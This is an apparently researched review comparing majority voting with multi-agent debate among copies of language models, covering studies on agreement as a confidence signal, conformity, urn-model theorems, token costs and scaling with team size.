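GPT-4.1 reached high agreement most often, but those answers were hardly more reliable than its answers overall. A system that accepted them automatically would be wrong almost half the time. In a small follow-up with ten samples per question, the newer Claude Opus 4.7 reached at least 80% agreement on 88% of the questions and was wrong on 36% of those. The mid-sized Claude Sonnet 4.6 was wrong on only 20% of its high-agreement answers.

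Agreement predicted correctness better on AIME than on GPQA in every comparison with the same model and prompt. One would expect this if mistakes scatter more across AIME's thousand possible answers than across GPQA's four.

Comparing a model's answers with each other does not reveal errors that it repeats in every sample. Tan and colleagues tested semantic entropy, a method that samples several answers, groups those with the same meaning, and treats a wide spread as a warning. They measured how often it would rate a random wrong answer as more suspicious than a random right one, where guessing gives 50%. Across four models and two sets of questions, the result was 82% to 92% for errors that varied between samples, but 36% to 54% for repeated errors. The poor result is almost true by definition, because repeated errors show no disagreement while some right answers show a little, so the errors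 can look safer.

Tan and colleagues trained a small network to detect errors from the model's internal activations. It did better on repeated errors, scoring 75% to 86% when trained and tested on the same kind of question. The model's internal state therefore contains some information about these errors that is missing from its answers.

*Truthfulness Does Not Scale Like Reasoning*, the conference version of Denisov-Blanch and colleagues' paper, suggests that agreement may be a useful warning that a question needs extra checking. Ding's results instead favour treating disagreement as the warning, because higher agreement was weakly associated with more correct answers in all twelve combinations of model, prompt and question set. Ding also found that stopping once the copies agreed used 60% fewer samples with no increase in errors.

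Even when all of a model's samples agree on the right answer, the model may answer differently in another context. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, collected 995 factual questions that a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model had answered correctly in all 30 samples. When they added misleading context to the prompt, accuracy fell from 100% to 33.8%. For example, the model always answered Marcelo Viana when asked which Brazilian was vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012, but it changed its answer when the prompt included several other agents who favoured Jacob Palis.

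In their main experiments on four models, the drops under pressure from other agents were smaller, roughly 11 to 29 points. A model kept its answer more often if it could also answer related questions about the same person or subject. Thirty matching samples did not distinguish these answers from the ones it gave up more easily, because every sample came from the same prompt, which included no disagreement.

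## Five copies that debate compared with five that only vote

A model can abandon a right answer when its prompt includes other agents' wrong ones. Debate relies on the same openness to influence, since copies must drop their own solutions when they read better ones. If this happened often enough, right answers could overtake common wrong ones, and debate would correct shared errors that voting cannot.

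### The original results

Du and colleagues introduced the debate method in 2023, hoping that the group would settle on an answer that had survived the copies' criticism of each other. They tested GPT-3.5 on 100 questions each from arithmetic, GSM8K and MMLU (a collection of multiple-choice exam questions). The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Task | One copy | Vote among three | Debate among three |
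|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic with six numbers | 67.0 | 69.0 | 81.8 |
| GSM8K | 77.0 | 81.0 | 85.0 |
| MMLU | 63.9 | – | 71.1 |
| Facts in biographies | 66.0 | – | 73.8 |
| Valid chess moves | 29.3 | – | 45.2 |

Debate scored highest on every task. Its lead over voting was large on arithmetic, but on GSM8K it was four problems out of 100, about equal to the standard error on each score. The last three rows have no voting score because, according to Du and colleagues, answers to those tasks are hard to compare. That is true of biographies, but MMLU answers are letters, which a program could easily have counted.

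Debate could help when a vote would tie. On one MMLU question, a puzzle about numbers on the faces of a cube, three copies gave three different answers. After reading each other's solutions, all three chose the right answer, which only one had given at first.

Du and colleagues also found many cases in which every participant began with a wrong answer and the debate still ended on the right one. The example they print in full is between two different models, ChatGPT and Google's Bard. The question is how long a 200 GB download takes if it runs for 40 minutes, is interrupted for 20 and then has to start again from the beginning. ChatGPT answered 120 minutes because it did not allow for downloading the whole file on the second attempt. Bard's answer of 100 minutes was also wrong, but its reply included the correct time for downloading the whole file. ChatGPT then used that step from Bard's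 reply, allowed the full 100 minutes for the second attempt, and reached the right answer of 160 minutes.

The paper does not report how often this happened, or how often a group that began with a right answer ended with a wrong one. A copy that fails once may succeed on a second attempt without help, so a few recoveries cannot show that the criticism caused them.

Du and colleagues described the copies as "agreeable" and found that prompts making them slower to change their answers led to longer debates and better final answers. The copies usually ended a debate with the same answer, but that answer was sometimes wrong, and their responses still confidently presented it as correct.

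### Early retests

Three copies that debate by answering once and then revising twice produce nine answers, while a vote among three copies uses three. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) repeated the GSM8K experiment with the same model and prompts, but compared debate with votes that used the same number of answers as the debate. They also used all 1,319 test problems instead of 100.

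| Answers per problem | Majority voting (%) | Debate among three copies (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 82.5 | – |
| 6 | 85.3 | 83.2 |
| 9 | 88.2 | 83.0 |

Debate was only slightly better than a vote among the three answers it started from. When both methods used nine answers, voting solved about 69 more problems than debate. The second exchange of the debate used three more answers and did not improve the result. Huang and colleagues concluded that debate on this test was another way of making answers consistent, in which the model, rather than a vote count, determined the final answer.

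Smit, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2023) tested more kinds of question in *Should we be going MAD?* but did not hold the number of answers equal across methods. They ran GPT-3.5 on seven multiple-choice sets covering medicine, science, common sense, trick arithmetic and chess, and tried several settings for each method. With the best setting on each set, Du and colleagues' debate method and majority voting (self-consistency) both average 52%. Debate scored higher on medical licensing questions (64% to 60%), while voting scored higher on the medical part of MMLU (78% to 73%). These averages are only a rough comparison, because picking the best setting after seeing the scores favors whichever method had more settings to choose from.

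Smit and colleagues thought debate might be harder to tune rather than worse. Their best evidence came from a different kind of debate, in which an "angel" answers, a "devil" argues against it, and a judge decides. This method scored lowest of all on the licensing questions, but highest once they told the participants to agree with each other 90% of the time. The devil had been disputing answers that were often right, so much of the gain may have come from arguing less. On the trick arithmetic, where the obvious answer is wrong, more disagreement helped. They also chose the 90% setting using 376 questions from the same set on which they then reported the record score.

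### Seven tests with five copies

Debate remained popular. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (2026) reviewed 141 studies and found that most used the same basic design as Du and colleagues. Researchers had adopted this design by convention, without systematically comparing it with alternatives.

The most thorough comparison of this design with voting is *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025). It tested five copies of Qwen2.5-7B or Llama-3.1-8B at temperature 1.0 on seven sets of 100 to 300 questions. The copies either voted on their first answers or debated for two, three or five rounds and then voted. A round here is one exchange after the copies have answered alone, so a two-round debate uses 15 answers per question and a five-round debate uses 30, compared with five for the vote.

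The table compares voting with two rounds of debate in which every copy reads all the other copies' answers. The formal logic and medicine questions come from MMLU and have four options each. The copies pick the most plausible continuation of a text in HellaSwag, answer everyday questions in CommonsenseQA, and choose which of two items people judged more helpful and harmless in HH-RLHF.

| Test | Qwen, one copy | Qwen, debate | Qwen, vote | Llama, one copy | Llama, debate | Llama, vote |
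|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 81.4 | 76.0 | 99.0 | 73.2 | 82.0 | 89.0 |
| GSM8K | 87.1 | 88.7 | 94.0 | 73.9 | 79.3 | 87.3 |
| Medicine | 78.7 | 80.5 | 79.4 | 74.4 | 78.7 | 82.0 |
| Formal logic | 49.1 | 55.6 | 54.0 | 37.9 | 52.4 | 51.6 |
| HellaSwag | 78.8 | 80.3 | 80.3 | 62.7 | 67.7 | 69.3 |
| CommonsenseQA | 81.5 | 85.7 | 83.0 | 67.7 | 72.7 | 78.0 |
| HH-RLHF | 47.7 | 49.7 | 48.7 | 44.4 | 52.3 | 49.7 |
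| Average | 72.1 | 73.8 | 76.9 | 62.0 | 69.3 | 72.4 |

On average, voting beat debate by about three points for both models, using a third as many answers. Choi and colleagues also had each copy read replies from only some of the others, which gave Llama its best debate score, 69.9%, still below its voting score. A third arrangement, in which one central copy combined the replies, did worse than a single copy. When every copy read all the others' replies, extending the debate from two rounds to five lowered Qwen's average from 73.8% to 70.5% and Llama's from 69.3% to 67.6%.

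Debate beat voting on some tests, but by small margins. Its largest gain with Qwen was eight questions out of 300, on CommonsenseQA. Its largest gain with Llama was also eight out of 300, on HH-RLHF, where all the scores are close to the 50% expected from guessing. With Qwen, debate also led by two questions on formal logic, but that lead is doubtful because another table in the paper gives 52.4% for the same debate instead of 55.6%, which would put it behind voting.

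Choi and colleagues repeated parts of the comparison with other copies:

- With Qwen2.5-32B, the best debate scored 94.0% on GSM8K and voting scored 94.3%. On HellaSwag both scored 86.7%.
- With three copies of GPT-4, two rounds of debate and voting were within about one point of each other on four tests.
- With copies of the small Qwen model prompted to act as a doctor, a mathematician and so on, voting won on GSM8K, 93.7% to 89.0%, and debate won on medicine, 84.2% to 82.4%.

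The medical result is a difference of five questions out of 272, too few to establish that roles make debate better than voting.

### How arithmetic and answer formats affect the result

With Qwen, voting beats debate by three points on average, almost entirely because it wins by 23 points on arithmetic. On the other six tests, debate averages 73.4% and voting 73.2%. With Llama, voting still leads by about 2.5 points when arithmetic is excluded.

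When the Qwen copies discussed arithmetic, their individual accuracy fell from 81.4% alone to 54.0% after one exchange. Persuasion by wrong answers probably doesn't explain the whole drop. If the copies had persuaded each other of the same wrong answers, the vote would have been right about as often as the individual copies. After five rounds, individual copies were right 49.4% of the time but their vote was right 67% of the time, so they still disagreed on many questions. Some replies may have had no readable final answer, for instance because they reached the 512-token limit first. The paper does not examine this possibility.

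The program that reads the answers can change whether debate or voting scores higher. Choi and colleagues asked every copy to end with its answer in a fixed format. When they instead scored Qwen on GSM8K with Du and colleagues' older answer-reading method, the ranking reversed.

| Scoring method | One copy (%) | Debate (%) | Vote (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed answer format | 87.1 | 88.7 | 94.0 |
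| Du and colleagues' method | 66.2 | 75.3 | 67.0 |

The older scoring method marked many right answers wrong because it failed to detect them in the text, and it missed fewer after a debate. Copies that read each other's replies may start to write their answers in the same way, which would raise the score without improving the reasoning. This might explain part of debate's early advantage, though the test used a newer model than the original experiments.

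### Why expected accuracy can stay the same

Choi and colleagues explain their results with a theorem about how a copy's belief changes when it reads other answers. They compare the process to the Pólya urn, a problem in probability.

Suppose each copy has an urn with 3 balls for the right answer and 2 for a wrong one. To answer, it draws a ball at random and puts it back, so it is right with probability 0.6. Five such copies answer, and each then adds a matching ball to its urn for each of the five answers. On average, three of the answers are right, so each urn now has an average of 6 balls for the right answer and 4 for the wrong one. The average probability of a right answer is still 0.6.

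The numbers make no difference. If the urn has S balls, a share p of them for the right answer, and the copy reads n answers that are each right with probability p, the expected new share is

(pS + pn) / (S + n) = p

A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value always equals its current value. Another example is a gambler's money in a fair game, which can go up or down at each turn, but the gambler can't expect to profit by playing longer. The table shows what can happen to the urn in one round.

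| Right answers among the five | Chance (%) | New belief in the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7.8 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 25.9 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 34.6 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 23.0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 7.7 | 0.4 |
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.3 |

The belief rises about as often as it falls, and the average of the last column, weighted by the chances, is 0.6.

The theorem requires each copy's belief to equal the average belief of the copies it reads, including itself. This holds when the copies start out identical and all read each other. It can fail when each copy reads only its neighbours in a line or ring, because copies in different positions then see different answers. Choi and colleagues expect short debates in these arrangements to stay close to a martingale.

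The researchers' evidence for the theorem is mixed. In the most direct test, they took copies partway through a debate on formal logic, ran the next round five times, and compared the average accuracy afterward with the accuracy before it. Across six such comparisons, the change ranged from −0.5 to +2.3 points, which fits the theorem well.

They also plot the copies' average accuracy over five rounds and describe it as essentially flat. But the plot starts after the first exchange, so it leaves out the largest changes, such as Qwen's fall on arithmetic from 81.4% to 54.0%. Llama's accuracy on CommonsenseQA rose from 67.7% to 71.7% in that exchange. Even within the plotted rounds, Qwen fell from 49.4% to 40.5% on formal logic. If accuracy were a martingale, a change that large on 126 questions would happen at most about one time in twenty. The theorem describes many of the later rounds fairly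 well, but not the whole debate.

### How agreement can grow without accuracy

The theorem is about the copies' average accuracy, and the accuracy of the group's vote can change even when that average does not. In the urn example, five copies voting on their first answers are right 68.3% of the time. If they answer again after one round of reading, each is still right 60% of the time on average, but the vote is right only 66.7% of the time. All five have read the same first answers, so when most of those are wrong, every copy becomes more likely to be wrong.

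The urn changes more slowly as it fills, because five new balls make less difference to fifty than to five. After many rounds, each copy's belief settles somewhere around 0.6, with a standard deviation of about 0.17, and the copies may keep giving different answers. The group becomes unanimous only if copies give recent answers more weight than the urn does.

Suppose instead that in each round every copy picks one of the five current answers at random and adopts it. If three of the five are right, each copy has a 60% chance of being right in the next round, so expected accuracy is again constant. The number of right answers changes from round to round until it reaches five or zero, then stays there because only one answer is left to adopt. A group that starts with three right answers ends up unanimously right 60% of the time and unanimously wrong 40% of the time.

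Voting then adds nothing, since five identical answers are no more accurate than one. On this question, the group ends up eight points less accurate than if the copies had voted on their first answers. On a question where each copy is right only 40% of the time, the same process would help, raising the group's accuracy from 31.7% with a vote on the first answers to 40%, the accuracy of a single copy.

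Debate also makes agreement weaker evidence that an answer is right. When five copies answer the first question separately and all agree, they are right 88% of the time, compared with 60% when they become unanimous by adopting each other's answers. Someone who sees only the five matching answers cannot tell which happened.

Real debates move towards unanimity. In *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection* (2025), Hu, Tan and colleagues ran debates among seven copies on JudgeBench, where a model decides which of two replies is better. The number of copies that were right varied widely before the debate, but by the second round most groups had either all seven right or none. In *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025), Chen, Niu and colleagues argue that debates aimed at consensus reach it too early, by filtering out disagreements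 that contained useful information.

### What the urn leaves out

The urn model adds one ball for each answer, right or wrong, regardless of the reasoning behind it. But debate is meant to let copies read each other's reasoning. A correct proof should persuade more copies than a mistaken one, and if it does, debate raises expected accuracy.

Suppose three of the five answers are right, and each right answer adds two balls while each wrong answer adds one. The urn goes from 3 right and 2 wrong balls to 9 and 4, and the belief in the right answer rises from 0.60 to 0.69. If the wrong answers are more persuasive and add two balls each while the right answers add one, the urn goes to 6 and 6, and the belief falls to 0.50. The theorem covers only the case where right and wrong answers are equally persuasive, so it cannot establish that they are.

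A copy might also find an error by thinking about the question again. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026), which builds on the same theorem, lists this among its limitations, along with the effect of the order in which a copy reads the answers. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) adds the copy's own critique to the urn as more balls. Expected belief in the right answer then rises if the share of these balls favouring it is larger than the copy's current belief. With five extra balls, four of them for the right answer, the average urn in the example would have 10 balls out of 15 for the right answer, or 0.67.

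The urn also offers another explanation for the recoveries that impressed Du and colleagues. If all five copies draw a wrong answer at first, each urn goes to 3 right and 7 wrong, so a copy still has a 30% chance of being right in the next round. A group can therefore start out entirely wrong and end up right without any copy correcting a mistake. However, the urn cannot reproduce the download problem, where one participant used a correct step from a wrong answer.

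### A theorem in favour of debate

Hu and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion from a model in which reasons do matter. They assume that each reply comes from some understanding of the question, which they call a latent concept. In the treasure-chest problem, one concept would be the correct reading of the clause about emeralds and another would be a misreading. A copy doesn't count the replies. It asks how probable each reply would be under each reading, multiplies these probabilities together, and updates its belief by Bayes' rule:

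new odds = old odds × (probability of the replies under the right reading / their probability under the wrong reading)

Suppose a copy starts with even odds between the right reading and the wrong one. One reply gives a clear correct solution that is 20 times as probable under the right reading as under the wrong one. Two others each contain a mistake that is 3 times as probable under the wrong reading. The new odds are 20 / (3 × 3), or about 2.2 to 1 in favour of the right reading (a probability of 69%), whereas a majority vote among the three replies would have chosen the wrong reading by two to one.

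Hu and colleagues present a proof that, under their assumptions, a debate is more likely to reach the right answer than a vote on the first answers. The most important assumption is that at least one first answer is a "seed", meaning it is more probable under the correct understanding than under any other. They also assume that the correct understanding makes right answers more likely, and that replies are independent once the understanding is fixed.

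In *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate*, Yoa, Sim and colleagues (2026) consider the two theorems compatible. In their account, debate is neutral when the copies are alike and exchange answers symmetrically, and it helps when there is a correct seed. But the urn example also includes right answers, and expected accuracy still does not rise. The theorems differ in how much influence they assume a right answer has. Choi and colleagues assume it counts the same as a wrong one, while Hu and colleagues treat a correct seed as evidence that the other copies can recognise.

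Even a recognisable seed can be too weak. If four copies make the mistake in the example instead of two, the odds become 20 / 81, and belief in the right reading falls to 20% even though the seed is still there. The assumptions that Hu and colleagues list allow this, so their guarantee also needs the seed to be strong enough to outweigh the wrong replies.

Shared errors make that harder. The formula treats each of the four mistakes as separate evidence, but if the model tends to misread the clause, four copies that misread it provide little more evidence than one. Counting the mistake only once would raise the probability assigned to the right reading from 20% to 87%. *Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE* (2025) uses the same kind of model and similarly concludes that debate can strengthen a correct idea when the replies are diverse and entrench a shared misconception when they are correlated.

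The experiments by Hu and colleagues do not conclusively support their theorem. They compared a vote among seven copies with a debate of up to ten rounds, using four model families and six question sets, two of which included images. Debate scored higher in 15 of the 22 comparisons, voting scored higher in six, and one was a tie. Most differences were within the margins of error. The table averages the results on the four text-only sets.

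| Model | Vote among seven (%) | Debate among seven (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 74.3 | 76.6 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 55.8 | 57.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 66.2 | 65.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64.2 | 62.7 |

For Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the two models that Choi and colleagues tested most, voting again has the higher average. The two papers therefore disagree less in their data than in their theorems. Gemini, the strongest of the four models, gained from debate on all six sets, by as much as four points on one. It may be better at recognising a good argument, but debate also had more answers to draw on, since seven copies debating for ten rounds can use 77 answers per question, compared with seven for the vote.

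## Copies that debate compared with copies that revise alone

A debate gives each copy another attempt at the question and shows it what the others wrote, so either could explain a rise in accuracy. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) separated the two effects in *The Cost of Consensus* by having some copies revise their answers without reading anyone else's.

### What each control isolates

For each question, ten copies of one model answered alone, revised twice and then voted. The revisions took place under one of three conditions:

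- debate, in which each copy read the other nine copies' answers, stated confidence and reasoning;
- revising alone, in which each copy saw its own previous answer and no replies from others;
- unrelated reasoning, in which each copy saw replies about different problems.

Comparing revised answers with first answers shows how much the extra attempts help. The unrelated replies lengthen the prompt without adding information about the question, so they show whether extra text alone distracts a copy. If debate does better than unrelated replies, the advantage should come from what the peers wrote about the question. Bertalanič and Fortuna note that the unrelated replies are an imperfect control, because reasoning about another arithmetic problem can still contain a useful method.

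The experiments used three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. GSM-Hard consists of GSM8K problems with much larger numbers, and MMLU-Hard covers five difficult MMLU subjects, such as college physics and formal logic. Qwen answered 1,017 GSM-Hard problems, and every other combination of model and test used 100 questions. Each combination was run three times. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

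| Test and model | One copy | Debate | Unrelated reasoning | Revising alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 25.6 | 58.8 | 63.2 | 61.0 |
| GSM-Hard, Ministral-3-8B | 24.7 | 20.7 | 31.3 | 48.3 |
| GSM-Hard, Llama-3.1-8B | 19.7 | 39.3 | 40.3 | 41.0 |
| MMLU-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 57.3 | 60.7 | 65.0 | 66.7 |
| MMLU-Hard, Ministral-3-8B | 53.7 | 62.0 | 65.3 | 65.3 |
| MMLU-Hard, Llama-3.1-8B | 46.0 | 45.0 | 43.7 | 47.7 |

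Revising alone beat debate in all six rows, but most of the gaps are small, and Llama's could be due to chance. The tests for the 100-question samples overstate significance because they count three runs over the same questions as 300 separate questions. Qwen's six-point gap on MMLU-Hard disappeared when Bertalanič and Fortuna raised the temperature from 0.4 to 0.7, with debate scoring 61.7% and revising alone 60.0%. The experiment shows no reliable benefit from reading other copies' answers, and serious harm in one case, Ministral on GSM-Hard.

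On GSM-Hard, at least one of Qwen's ten first answers was right on only 39.7% of the problems, so a vote on those answers could not have scored higher than that. Debate scored 58.8%, but copies that revised alone did slightly better. Without that control, the gain over voting would have seemed to come from the discussion.

The extra attempts probably helped so much because the prompt limited the first ones to four lines. When Bertalanič and Fortuna told a single Qwen copy to work carefully and check its calculations, it scored 43.5% instead of 25.6%.

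The short replies also limit what the experiment shows about debate. Qwen's whole replies on GSM-Hard averaged only about 80 tokens, so the program that cut each peer's reasoning to 140 tokens rarely removed anything, and the copies had little reasoning to check. The experiment does not rule out that longer arguments would have been easier to evaluate.

### Better copies, worse votes

In half of the combinations, debate made the average copy more accurate and the vote less accurate.

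| Test and model | Average copy, alone (%) | Average copy, debate (%) | Vote, alone (%) | Vote, debate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 54.0 | 56.1 | 61.0 | 58.8 |
| GSM-Hard, Llama-3.1-8B | 32.2 | 36.9 | 41.0 | 39.3 |
| MMLU-Hard, Llama-3.1-8B | 42.4 | 43.8 | 47.7 | 45.0 |

For Qwen, voting added seven points when the copies had revised alone and less than three when they had debated. Debate already moves copies towards the popular answer, which provides some of the benefit of voting, so the vote itself adds less, as in the urn example.

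### Conformity, abandoned answers and outvoted answers

Bertalanič and Fortuna attribute debate's weak results to three failures. Each is real in some of their data, but the highest figures need care.

The paper's rate of conformity reaches 85.5%, for Qwen on MMLU-Hard. The paper introduces this rate as the chance that a copy abandons its own reasoning for the most common peer answer, but tables in the appendix define it as the share of all copies whose answer matches that one, including copies that held it from the start. On these questions, an average of 87.2% of the Qwen copies already agreed before the debate. A reasoning model, Qwen3-8B, later scored 97.4% on the same measure in a round where only 2.2% of its answers changed.

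The final level of agreement is better evidence. On GSM-Hard, 83.5% of Qwen copies agreed after debating, compared with 73.0% after revising alone. For Llama, the figures were 67.6% and 46.5%. Reading other copies' answers did increase agreement on these problems, though some of the copies that changed their answers switched to the correct one.

*Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026) counted how often 23 models gave up correct MMLU answers after peers asserted a wrong one. The models gave up 11.2% of their correct answers when there was one peer and 22.8% when four peers agreed on the wrong answer. With four peers, 83.6% of the replacement answers were the one the peers had named.

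The second failure is abandoning a right answer after reading peers' responses. Ministral had the highest rate on GSM-Hard, where 70.0% of its right answers became wrong at the next revision. The rate was between 6.9% and 21.4% in the other five combinations of model and benchmark. Peers did not necessarily cause those losses, because Qwen copies abandoned 6.9% of their right answers on GSM-Hard when they debated and 6.2% when they revised alone.

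Ministral's losses come from reading the other copies' answers. The accuracy of its majority vote on GSM-Hard fell from 27.7% to 20.7% over the debate, but rose to 48.3% when the copies revised alone. In 100 cases, the copies that revised alone solved a problem that the debating copies did not. In 56 of those cases, more than half of the debating copies had started with the right answer, so a vote before the debate would have solved the problem.

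An early version of the MMLU-Hard test understated Ministral's debate score because it limited each reply to 350 tokens, and 82.2% of replies in the last round ended before stating an answer. Raising the limit to 1,024 tokens fixed this and increased the score from 40.7% to 62.0%. The GSM-Hard test kept the 350-token limit, but replies there averaged only about 113 tokens during the debate, so cut-off replies are unlikely to explain most of the damage.

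Whether revision helps on balance also depends on how many copies start out right. Let a be the chance that a right copy abandons its answer and r the chance that a wrong copy corrects its own. If a share p of the copies is right, the next round changes that share by

(1 − p)r − pa

Debate raises accuracy only while p, the share of copies that are right, is below r/(r + a), where r is the share of wrong copies that become right and a is the share of right copies that become wrong. For Qwen on MMLU-Hard, r was 18.9% and a was 12.9%, which puts the balance point at 59%. The copies finished the debate at 59.9%. With about 60 of every 100 copies right, roughly eight lose a right answer and eight gain one, though Bertalanič and Fortuna call this a net improvement because r is larger than a. For Ministral on GSM-Hard, the balance point is 13%, and the copies finished at 14.4%.

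In the third failure, the majority outvotes a right answer that at least one copy still gives. With debate, the oracle gap was largest for Ministral on GSM-Hard, where at least one copy was right on 53.0% of the problems and the vote was right on only 20.7%, a gap of 32.3 points. But a large gap doesn't show that debate caused it, because on MMLU-Hard the gap was larger for all three models when the copies revised alone. For Llama, it was 41.7 points instead of 24.3. When the copies' answers vary more, at least one is more likely to be the right letter, sometimes by luck.

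### What the reading costs

Debate used 2.2 to 3.4 times as many tokens as revising alone, according to the paper's totals (its abstract gives 2.1 as the lower figure). Nearly all the extra tokens were text that the copies read. On each GSM-Hard problem, the debating Qwen copies read 15,812 tokens and wrote 2,428, while copies revising alone read 3,060 and wrote 2,336. Providers usually charge less for reading than for writing, so the price difference would be smaller than the token difference.

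Showing each copy the responses of two peers instead of nine reduced Qwen's total token use on GSM-Hard from 18,240 to 8,251 and left accuracy about the same. Debate with fewer peers still did not beat revising alone, which used 5,396 tokens.

On MMLU-Hard, ten copies did no better than one. A single Qwen copy told to work carefully scored 66.7% with 619 tokens. Ten copies revising alone scored the same with 6,170 tokens, and debate scored 60.7% with 17,401. Using ten copies did help on GSM-Hard, where the group revising alone scored 17.5 points higher than the single careful copy.

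Reading can also leave a copy with too little room to think. Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2026), in *Think More or Read More?*, studied copies that must read and write within a fixed window of W tokens. If the question takes q tokens and each of n − 1 peer messages takes m, the room left for reasoning, apart from a small overhead, is

g = W − q − (n − 1)m

If the context window holds 1,000 tokens, the question takes 150 and each message from another copy takes 100, a copy in a group of three has 650 tokens left for its own solution. In a group of eight it has 150, which may not be enough to finish. The estimated best group size was about five for Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K, one of the settings studied.

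Nguyen and colleagues compared voting with debate at 980 combinations of context window size and group size, using five open models and four kinds of task. Voting did as well as debate or better in 93% of them, and debate did significantly better in 0.5%. The gap almost vanished when the context window was large, so debate fell behind in these experiments mainly because reading the other copies' answers left less space for reasoning.

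They also found that a single copy rereading its own drafts lost accuracy faster than a debating group did. *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026) found that such a copy scored lower than one that answered once. These results are compatible with *The Cost of Consensus*, where ten copies revised separately and then voted, because the vote could remove mistakes that only a few copies had introduced. Debate did better in the compute-efficiency study, where it beat voting by 1.3 points with similar compute.

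### A law for teams of one to thirty copies

In a longer study, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, varied the number of copies from 1 to 30. The title refers to Maximilien Ringelmann, a French engineer who found that people pulling a rope together each pull less hard as the group grows. Bertalanič and Fortuna describe how much each copy contributes with the formula

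effective number / N = 1 / (1 + c(N − 1)N^(−β))

This is the formula for the effective number of voters with the correlation ρ replaced by c × N^(−β), which allows correlation to fall as the team grows. The value of β decides what happens in large teams:

- If β is 0, correlation stays the same and the effective number approaches 1/c. With c = 0.5, no team is worth more than two.
- If β is between 0 and 1, the effective number keeps growing, but slowly. At β = 0.25, doubling it eventually takes sixteen times as many copies.
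- If β is 1 or more, the effective number grows in proportion to the team.

The table gives their estimates for Qwen2.5-7B.

| Test | c and β, first answers | c and β, revising alone | c and β, debate | Effective number of 30, alone | Effective number of 30, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Hard | 0.93, 0 | 0.84, 0.01 | 0.85, 0 | 1.21 | 1.12 |
| GSM-Hard | 0.43, 0.25 | 0.34, 0.25 | 0.57, 0.01 | 6.10 | 1.79 |
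| GPQA | 0.86, 0 | 0.78, 0.01 | 0.81, 0 | 1.29 | 1.15 |

Under debate, β is close to zero on all three tests, and 1/c gives ceilings of about 1.2, 1.8 and 1.2.

The formula's almost perfect fit is weak evidence for it. If the copies nearly always agree, the effective number stays near 1, and dividing it by N gives a curve close to 1/N, which the formula can match with c near 1. Predicting the results of larger teams from those of smaller ones is a harder test. Bertalanič and Fortuna used only teams of two, three and five copies to predict the effective number for teams of up to thirty, with an average error of 5.5% for Qwen and 11.9% for Llama. Assuming a constant correlation worked nearly as well, with errors of 8.3% and 14.1%, so β matters mainly on GSM-Hard.

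They also derive how fast debate should produce agreement. Suppose each peer that holds the majority answer persuades a dissenter with probability α. A dissenter that reads k such peers per round then still holds its answer after t rounds with probability (1 − α)^(kt). This depends only on the product of peers and rounds, so reading two peers for six rounds should have about the same effect as reading four for three. On GSM-Hard with ten copies, those two arrangements ended at similar levels of agreement, 0.66 and 0.69 on a scale from 0 to 1. However, the persuasion rate was not constant across team sizes, falling from 6.2% per peer in teams of five to 1.4% in teams of thirty.

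### What the effective number counts

The effective number in the table counts distinct answers, weighted by how common they are. It equals 2^H, where H is the entropy of the answers in bits. Thirty identical answers give 1, an even split between two answers gives 2, and thirty different answers give 30. The number doesn't depend on whether the answers are right, so a unanimous team scores 1 even if its answer is wrong.

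On MMLU-Hard, the ceiling was already low before any copy had read another's reply. The copies nearly all chose the same letter in their first answers, which alone gives c = 0.93 and a ceiling of 1.1. Bertalanič and Fortuna are roughly right that thirty debating copies produce no more diversity there than one, but debate did not cause this.

Reading peers' answers did make a large difference on GSM-Hard, cutting the effective number from 6.1 to 1.8. Most of the lost variety was of little use to the vote, because the effective number is also high when copies scatter over many wrong answers. The error correlation defined earlier depends only on which copies are right. It was 0.69 for copies revising alone and 0.91 for debating copies, which makes thirty copies equivalent to 1.4 and 1.1 independent voters, respectively.

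### The same accuracy with or without peers

The next table compares accuracy and unanimous errors in teams of thirty Qwen copies.

| Test | One copy (%) | Vote, alone (%) | Vote, debate (%) | Unanimously wrong, alone (%) | Unanimously wrong, debate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Hard | 55.5 | 58.7 | 57.9 | 24 | 30 |
| GSM-Hard | 10.0 | 28.2 | 26.4 | 3 | 26 |
| GPQA | 30.3 | 31.3 | 31.8 | 35 | 48 |

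An ordinary significance test can miss a difference when there are too few questions. Bertalanič and Fortuna therefore used an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out a difference larger than a chosen size. They set that size at five points and ruled out a larger gap in either direction on all three benchmarks. The GPQA result is weaker evidence than the others because no method scored much above the 25% expected from guessing.

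Much of the gain from revising on GSM-Hard, from 10% to between 26% and 28%, may come from reasoning before answering. The prompt told each copy to answer first and explain afterwards, so the first answers came before any written reasoning. When copies revised alone, they could read the explanation they had just written. In *The Cost of Consensus*, where the same model reasoned before answering, one copy scored 25.6% on GSM-Hard on its first attempt.

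On GSM-Hard, debate made the copies agree unanimously more often, but their unanimous answers became more likely to be wrong than right. The share of problems with a unanimous right answer rose from 9% to 21%, and the share with a unanimous wrong answer rose from 3% to 26%.

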